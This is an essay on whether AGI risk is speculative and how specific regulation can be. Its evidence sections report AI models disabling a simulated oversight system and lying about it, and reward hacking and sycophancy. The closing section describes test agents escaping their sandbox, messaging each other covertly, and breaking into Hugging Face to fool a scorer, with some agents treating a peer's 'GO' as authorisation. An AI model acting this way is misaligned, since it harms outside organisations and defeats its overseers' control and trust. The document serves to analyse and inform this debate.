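# Whether the risk from artificial general intelligence is speculative, and how specific rules about it can be

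## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems, that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it. Researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be, and legislators disagree about what the law should require before anyone builds it. Two claims often appear together in these debates. The first is that the risk from AGI is speculative. The second is that nobody can say what AGI will be like or how it will behave, so recommendations for regulating it must stay broad.

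### What counts as AGI

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks matter and which people the machine must match. Published definitions differ on these points, so they cover different systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, divides AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. A system's level depends on how well it does most cognitive tasks compared with adults who have the relevant skill (for writing English, adults who are literate and fluent in it). "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the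 99th, while superintelligence outperforms everyone. Because AGI must also be broad, the chess program Stockfish is still narrow AI even though it beats every human player. An AGI system must be able to learn new skills, but it does not need a robot body.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, draw on psychology instead. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and they measure it with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. Ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each count for a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and warn that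 a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

These definitions classify GPT-4 and its contemporaries very differently. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models already were AGI, because they could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT on their lowest level and judged that no public system had reached the second. They matched OpenAI's charter definition to the "Exceptional" level, three levels above ChatGPT. A future system that did most paid work better than people but formed no lasting memories might likewise satisfy the charter but fail the psychological test. Conversely, a system could pass the psychological test and still lack the specialised know-how to outperform professionals, since Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their measure.

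Some of the disagreement about AGI is therefore about words. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AGI will arrive, traces much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differing definitions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, says that weak empirical grounding makes it harder for policymakers to design effective governance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of about 80 people in the US Capitol, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term".

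A legislator can avoid much of this difficulty by writing rules about specific dangerous kinds of AI, which need no agreed definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds that could arrive before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against a power grid, and one that can carry out all of AI research without human input. Most recent laws take a similar approach and regulate frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

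### The harms at issue

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with the help of more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm arises. One category is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Criminals already use AI in scams and blackmail, and criminal and state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from biological weapons is graver but less certain, because it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hinder people who want to make them.

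Accidents happen without anyone intending harm, such as when a system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice, and someone relies on it. The risk is greater with AI agents, which act with little human oversight, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

Loss of control is the case in which stepping in no longer works. AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is hard or impossible. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described one way this might come about: a system that pursues a goal over a long period, with little supervision, might deceive people or avoid shutdown because doing so helps it reach the goal. (The safety report also covers systemic risks, such as lost jobs, which raise other questions.)

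The dispute over the word "speculative" is mainly about loss of control, since harms such as fraud already happen. Bengio and colleagues found robust empirical evidence for some risks, including harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They said the evidence for risks from future capabilities consisted of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They reviewed work published before December 2025, so their review does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems.

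### What each claim says

A risk is speculative if the evidence for it falls short of a stated standard, so the first claim is incomplete until the speaker names the standard. The best case for the claim is that nobody has built AGI, by the more demanding definitions, and so nobody has seen it do harm. The argument for danger relies on theory, laboratory experiments and forecasts, and the forecasters have a poor record. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable spoke of "wild expectations" going back to the field's beginnings, and some people hold that AGI is too incoherent or too distant an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. On this view, regulation would take money and effort now to address a danger that has been argued for but not observed.

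The second claim is about how specific rules should be. A rule's specificity is how exactly it defines whom it covers, what triggers it, what they must then do and how compliance is judged. People who make the claim reason that a rule built around a mistaken picture of AGI will fail to fit the real one, or will oblige companies to guard against the wrong failure for years. Bengio and colleagues take that worry seriously, writing that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. If the claim is right, advisers should keep to measures that make sense however AGI develops. The roundtable did more or less this. Its participants could not agree on when AGI would come, but they converged on "no-regrets" steps that require no confident prediction, such as building up the government's ability to test models and rehearsing for emergencies.

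### Why the second does not follow from the first

Both claims start from ignorance, which is probably why people confuse them. The first is about how good the reasons are for expecting harm, while the second is about what form the technology and its failures will take. A person can know a great deal about one question and very little about the other.

Influenza pandemics are among the best-documented dangers, though nobody knows which strain will cause the next one. People can also describe a disaster precisely when there is almost no reason to expect it. In 2008, for example, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

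Investigators have ample evidence that attackers use AI, but it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, according to Bengio and colleagues. By contrast, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The evidence for this capability was thin, but the capability was specific enough for the companies to guard against it.

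Broad wording may also be bad for sceptics. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the ban would cover AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, and regulators would have to work out which improvements are ordinary and which produce a banned system. Someone who thinks the risk is speculative has more to fear from a ban worded this broadly than from a narrow duty to run a particular test.

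So the second claim needs its own premise, that nobody can predict how AGI will behave. That could be true even if the danger were certain. But it doesn't by itself show that rules must be broad, because a legislature can require a company to test a model and report the results without knowing what the tests will show.

### Recommendations and laws

A regulatory recommendation is advice about what the law should require or how officials should apply it. It isn't binding, and almost anyone can make one. The roundtable's menu of policy options came from a non-governmental body. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, recommends how California should carry out a law it had already passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap in which the Leadership Now Project,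 a business leaders' group, asks Congress to make companies report AI incidents and to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some expert bodies deliberately present evidence without recommending specific policies, as the *International AI Safety Report* does.

AI companies also recommend rules for themselves. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline of possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. That wait is much more specific than anything on the roundtable's menu, although both documents deal with technology that does not yet fully exist. Representative Greg Casar, who wants an outright ban on superintelligence,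 replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

In the United States, a recommendation becomes federal law when both houses of Congress pass a bill and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. State legislatures and governors can do the same for their own states. Agencies can then write binding rules within the powers a statute gives them. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt them.

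Governments can also pressure companies without passing a law. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September that the administration had not released the text, so outsiders could not judge whether the framework was broad or specific.

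### From hypothesis to statute

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. For some years policymakers treated the idea as a hypothesis. A 2016 White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

The tone had begun to change by 2023. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues reviewed literature up to January 2023 for *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). They wrote that AI's dangers had gone from hypotheticals to actual issues, though their examples were disinformation and automated hate speech. Morris and colleagues thought that AGI itself had become practically relevant in the near term, but in discussing extreme risks, Morris and colleagues still wrote that "some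 speculate" about systems that deceive people and accumulate resources.

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, with duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks remain uncertain even as these requirements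 are introduced.

At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats won both houses in November but face a Republican president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For now the federal government relies on a voluntary accord. Its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, when Sanders plans to revive his proposed ban.

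## What makes a risk speculative

Someone who calls a risk speculative may mean that nobody has seen the harm happen, that nobody has tested the mechanism behind it, that nobody can give it a defensible probability, or that no observation could count against the claim that the risk exists. One of these objections can apply to a risk when the others don't, and each needs a different reply.

### Four meanings of the word

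Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse if heavy lorries keep crossing it. Nobody has observed this harm, but that is a weak objection to closing the bridge, because nobody would ever observe a collapse that the closure prevented.

The engineer's mechanism, by contrast, is well tested, because laboratories have been bending and breaking steel for well over a century. If the engineer blamed a new kind of vibration that nobody had measured, the mechanism would be untested, and the bridge's owner could reasonably ask for an experiment. Most mechanisms are chains of several causes, so a mechanism can be partly tested, with some links confirmed and the rest still guesswork.

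The probability can be missing even when the mechanism is sound. The engineer might know exactly how the bridge would fail but have no idea how many heavy lorries will use it. A probability is defensible if the person who gives it can point to something that supports it, such as a record of similar cases or a model with a history of good predictions. (Forecasters have published many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they disagree about whether any of them meets this standard.)

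Finally, a claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. If the engineer said that the bridge was doomed but would not say when or under what load, the bridge could stand for 500 years without proving the engineer wrong. This is the most serious complaint because research can supply a missing observation, test or number, but it can't help with a claim that fits every result.

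### Unlikely, distant and unprecedented risks

A risk can be unlikely and distant without being speculative. In 2021 NASA scientists gave the asteroid Bennu a chance of about 1 in 2,700 of hitting the Earth on 24 September 2182. This risk isn't speculative in any important sense, because a spacecraft had helped to measure the orbit, asteroids have hit the Earth before, and further tracking could rule the collision out.

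*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who described the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". Calling a risk unlikely is a claim about its probability, so the phrase would contradict itself if "speculative" meant that nobody can defend a probability. Mitchell probably meant that she doubted the proposed mechanism, because she went on to say that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

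Other critics use "speculative" as the opposite of "immediate". Swoboda and colleagues cite Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation and lost privacy rather than speculative future risks. This may be a good argument about priorities, but how far off a danger is does not show how well anyone understands it.

"Unprecedented" is the easiest of these words to confuse with "unobserved". A meltdown at a newly built reactor is unobserved, but it has precedents at other reactors. The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, had no precedent, but its physicists had spent years measuring how uranium and plutonium split.

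### Where the law draws the line

Judges have had to decide how much support a feared harm needs before officials may act on it. The leading European case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The European Union's member governments, acting through the Council, withdrew the drug's authorisation in December 1998. They feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and that the resistance would pass to people, so that related medicines would stop working (Segnana 2002, in *The Precautionary Principle*).

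The evidence was far from complete. Danish officials, who had already banned the drug, relied on a report from a laboratory that conceded there was no acute threat, because doctors in Denmark did not yet use that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures for how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then produced a study on live rats with evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, went to court.

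It lost in September 2002. The Court of First Instance held that a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". But the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or how serious it would be. They needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and if they overruled their own experts, they had to give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The judges cited three studies that supported a link between feeding the drug to animals and resistance in people. They did not require governments to wait for the harm to occur, because the purpose of acting was to prevent it.

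Under *Pfizer*, a risk can be more than speculative even if nobody has observed the harm or quantified the risk, but not if the mechanism is untested and no scientific results support it. The court's press release, which Times Higher Education reproduced, adds that a risk must involve some probability of harm, though the officials in this case never had to calculate one. The standard is fairly easy to meet, because the judges looked only for a manifest error and did not decide which scientists were right.

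American environmental law used similar words. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, replaced that requirement by amending the rule, 40 CFR 1502.22. Agencies now had to consider catastrophic effects even if the probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and was not "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, agreeing that worst-case analysis could give too much weight to highly speculative harms.

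That rule is no longer in force. The Council renumbered it in 2020 and, after an executive order from President Trump, withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective April 2025. The Act still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Each agency now has more freedom to decide which effects qualify, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on such questions.

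*Mothers for Peace*, a 2006 case, concerned a risk that a regulator had called speculative. A power company wanted to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and local residents asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the stored fuel. The Commission refused, arguing among other things that an attack was too remote and speculative and that nobody could usefully measure the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the Commission. According to LexPlug's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Case Brief*, a study aid, one reason was that the security measures the Commission had taken since September 2001 showed that it considered the threat credible.

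The judges also rejected the argument that an agency can ignore a risk because nobody can quantify it. In a Supreme Court brief, the Justice Department asked whether an agency must consider a risk that can't be quantified well enough to help it decide. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2007, so agencies still had to consider such risks in the western states. Another appeals court disagreed with the Ninth Circuit in 2009 about whether the Act covers terrorism. The Commission carried out the study for Diablo Canyon and concluded that the storage plan would have no significant effect, and the Ninth Circuit let that conclusion stand in 2011.

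The stakes also differed: in the American case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only had to write an analysis, while in the European case Pfizer lost a market. It seems reasonable to demand more evidence for a ban than for a study, so a risk could be too speculative to justify a ban but still justify a study.

### Ozone loss, 1974 to 1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, it gives up its oxygen, and the chlorine can react with another ozone molecule.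 One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle many thousands of times.

Nobody had observed a loss of ozone due to CFCs that could be distinguished from natural variation. But chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and the theory made testable predictions. It predicted that the stratosphere would contain chlorine monoxide, as well as CFCs that became scarcer with height as sunlight destroyed them. Researchers found both within about two years. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the basic theory in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

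The predictions of how much ozone would be lost were much less accurate than the chemistry behind them. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss was about 7% in 1976, rose above 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984. Then in May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No one had predicted this. The ozone hole depended on reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere, which the earlier models left out.

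Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the cause but did not know where the damage would first appear or how dramatic it would be. In 1978 nobody had yet observed the damage, and its probable size was in dispute, but the mechanism had been tested, so the risk was not speculative in that sense. Governments that acted then had good evidence that the gases reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which was the part of the theory that mattered to a ban on spray cans.

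### Self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a different danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If some escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might multiply until they consumed all life on Earth. People called this "grey goo". The fear reached a wide audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*.

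Like ozone loss in 1974, this harm had not been observed. Drexler argued that the mechanism was possible because living cells are already molecular machines that copy themselves. But nobody had built a mechanical version, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could. He said a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they picked up.

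The idea was partly testable. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much heat such machines would give off and found that a fast-spreading swarm would be hot enough to detect. This offered a way to detect the goo if it existed, but no reason to think that it ever would.

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more worried about ordinary nanoparticles, which factories were already making, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. That same year Drexler himself argued in a co-written paper that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators and that an accidental outbreak was unlikely. No laboratory has since built a machine that can copy itself from whatever materials are around it.

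In their first year, the warnings about ozone and Drexler's nanomachines would have looked fairly similar to a legislator, since each came from a qualified person with a theory and no victims. Tests soon supported the ozone theory, but the first step in Drexler's, that someone could build the machines, never gained any support. The US National Research Council said in a 2006 review that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. Few people looked for evidence, though, so the lack of it counts for less than it would after a serious search.

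### The argument that AGI risk is unfalsifiable

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known proponent of the view that the danger from AGI is speculative in the most damaging sense. He set it out in a June 2023 essay, which Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, called a manifesto. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were getting into a danger zone.

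Andreessen made the same case on Lex Fridman's podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from the podcast into premises. Slightly condensed, his runs as follows:

1. Arguments that AI threatens human existence have no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
2. Claims like that are religious speculation and not science.
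3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
5. People who make the claim contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
6. A contradictory argument cannot be a sound scientific claim.
7. An argument that is both unfalsifiable and contradictory is unfounded speculation.
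8. So arguments about an uncontrollable superintelligent AI are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Andreessen did not state premises 4, 6 and 7 himself. The language models added them because the argument needs them.

Premise 1 is true of some claims about AGI. "AGI could one day escape human control" has no deadline and describes no particular system, so no number of systems that stay under control would refute it. But the same is true of any claim that something could happen. The opposite claim, that AGI will never escape control, is falsifiable, though it would be falsified only if AGI did escape, and by then the disaster would have happened.

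A risk can also go untested because testing it would be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that nobody should test whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one.

They therefore looked at whether they could use theory instead. They took the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if a machine pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and asked what a mathematical model would need to assess a typical argument for it. The model could not treat "human" and "harm" as basic concepts, because the argument depends on how hard such concepts are to define. The machine would have to be able to take apart almost anything in its environment and have some way around the restrictions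 that people place on it. Experts would also have to be able to work out the machine's best strategy and prove that it was the best. Each requirement makes the model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that, whether or not the danger is real, current science might be unable to detect it.

This undermines the step from "nobody can test this" to "this is nothing to worry about", but it isn't evidence of danger, and Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their hypothesis is true. They also distinguish it from a quantitative version, which would specify how much optimisation it takes to cause harm. Without such a figure, a believer can respond to any example of a harmless machine by saying that it has not yet pursued its goal hard enough.

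Premise 1 is much less convincing when applied to more detailed arguments. Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky claimed on the same podcast that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, and that a system that understood its surroundings and could find security flaws would be able to escape. Anyone can check the first claim, and researchers can test the second on a closed network. But nobody can safely test his final step, in which the escaped system improves itself until it can kill everyone.

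The standard answer to the charge of contradiction in premise 5 is that being good at reaching a goal is different from having the right goal. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold. A very capable machine could pursue a badly specified goal in the same way, and its capability would make the result worse. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of Andreessen's objection in 2022. They argued that the case for danger relies on two ideas of intelligence. The machine needs broad intelligence to outdo people at everything, but only a narrow skill at choosing means if it is never to question its goal. They doubt that one argument can use both. This is a serious dispute about whether the mechanism makes sense, which would be impossible if the claim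 had no content.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a concern can be legitimate without being scientific. The Ninth Circuit made a regulator study the risk of a terrorist attack even though nobody could assign it a useful probability, and the judges did not ask whether the fear of an attack was a scientific theory.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the popular objection that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it, such as building a fully automated economy or giving a machine access to weapons, and that people could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that if a doomsday computer worries you, you shouldn't build one. This objection is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's argument, because if people would notice the danger approaching in time to stop it, there must be something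 to observe.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down and might already have copied itself elsewhere. They may be right, but if a dangerous system would hide the signs of danger, good behaviour is no longer evidence of safety, and the claim begins to look like the kind Andreessen complains about. Someone who uses this reply should say what would still count as evidence of safety.

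Sceptics can run into the same problem with the other objection, that AI could only be catastrophic through human failings such as greed and carelessness, so guarding against those is enough. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a counterexample in which separate research teams each behave responsibly but their combined results are dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the objection is true by definition and is no help in deciding what to guard against.

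Unlike Andreessen, most optimists about AI risk seem to think that the pessimists are wrong about how AI will develop, not that they have said nothing testable. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from hundreds of podcast episodes and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present or past facts, and 11% over values. The speakers were all guests on a single podcast, and the method has no separate category for disputes over what counts as evidence, so it may understate how common those disputes are.

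### Which meanings could apply to AGI

A catastrophe caused by AGI is unobserved, but that would be just as true the day before one happened.

Whether the mechanism is untested has to be judged separately for each step. In the usual account of loss of control, developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want, the system pursues that goal capably, it resists when people try to correct it, and the resistance works. Researchers can look for the first three steps in systems much weaker than AGI, but they then have to argue that the results apply to stronger ones. They can test the fourth only on a small scale. The probability could be missing too, because there are no past AGIs to count and any estimate has to rest on something else.

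Whether a claim about AI risk is falsifiable depends on its wording. If someone claims that an advanced system will pass every test and turn on people afterwards, the system's passing those tests can't show that the claim is wrong. A prediction that models trained in a particular way will try to avoid being shut down in a particular experiment is falsifiable, because the experiment may show that they don't.

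## Which parts of the case for AGI risk have evidence behind them

The usual case for worrying about AGI is a chain of five claims:

1. Companies are building broadly capable AI systems.
2. These systems sometimes pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. They sometimes act outside their authority in the real world.
4. AI speeds up AI research, so more capable systems arrive sooner.
5. Together, these things lead to a lasting loss of control.

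A claim is observed if people have seen what it describes in working systems, partly observed if they have seen only a weaker version, and inferred if it rests on reasoning from other evidence. The argument for catastrophe doesn't strictly depend on faster research, since companies could build a dangerous system at the ordinary pace, but it does depend on the loss of control. Someone can therefore accept every other claim on the list and still call the catastrophe speculative.

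### El Louadi's two levels of risk

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argues that the evidence for the most alarming claims is missing. It responds to two other 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A table in the paper divides the risks of AI into "observable" and "speculative". The observable risks are lost jobs, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power in a few companies. The speculative ones are a misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with what people want, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each new version designs a better one. The table lists the current impact of both speculative risks as "None observed".

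The entry is accurate for the extreme events it describes, but the two levels are less distinct than they look. Job loss is one of the observable risks, yet it is partly a forecast, because the table supports it with an estimate that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

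The table also has no row for an AI system that breaks into a company's computers. In his text, El Louadi classifies the general difficulty of making AI do what people want as observable and fairly easy to deal with. He says catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but cites no study. His scheme covers ordinary faults and the end of the world, but most of what happened in 2026 falls between them.

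He also argues that people should be more sceptical because no self-improving machine has appeared in the sixty years since 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better ones. But for most of that time no computer could write a useful program from a plain request, let alone do AI research, so no machine could have shown the effect. Only the last few years without one are therefore much evidence against Good's suggestion.

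El Louadi also complains that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power of large technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues examined this argument and found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of hype and investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused the investment and that the worry followed. Even if companies do profit from warnings about AI, the warnings could still be true.

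### Capable systems and unintended aims

There is clear evidence that companies are building broadly capable systems. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture. El Louadi calls current models narrow, but that is hard to reconcile with a single model that can do mathematics, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whether or not it counts as AGI.

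The evidence for unintended aims is also good, and some of it is quite old. A system can acquire the wrong aim because its designers reward something that only resembles what they want. Designers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another experiment, researchers used human feedback to improve a model's answers, and the model became better at convincing people it was right without being right more often.

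A system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

More recent models have done worse things in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about it when questioned. Because the instruction encouraged such behavior, the experiment is stronger evidence that models can behave this way than that they are inclined to.

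El Louadi points out that models flatter their users, which he takes as a sign of excessive deference and not of cold ambition. He is probably right that flattery doesn't show ambition, but it is still an example of an unintended aim, because the models give agreeable answers when the companies wanted helpful ones. Neither side seems to doubt that such aims occur, and the serious dispute is about how bad they can become.

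### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, most of this evidence came from games, simulations and conversations. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the tests on isolated virtual computers and with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found the cause through a security alert on 19 July, three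 days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents did it. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

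They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible to complete honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were wrong about the scorer, as it turned out. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. (Words such as "believed" describe what the agents wrote and did, and imply nothing about consciousness.)

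The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

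OpenAI blames a combination of causes: the agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks they couldn't solve, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model that did most of the damage. It found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system had become more common during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI may have unintentionally taught the model to do this.

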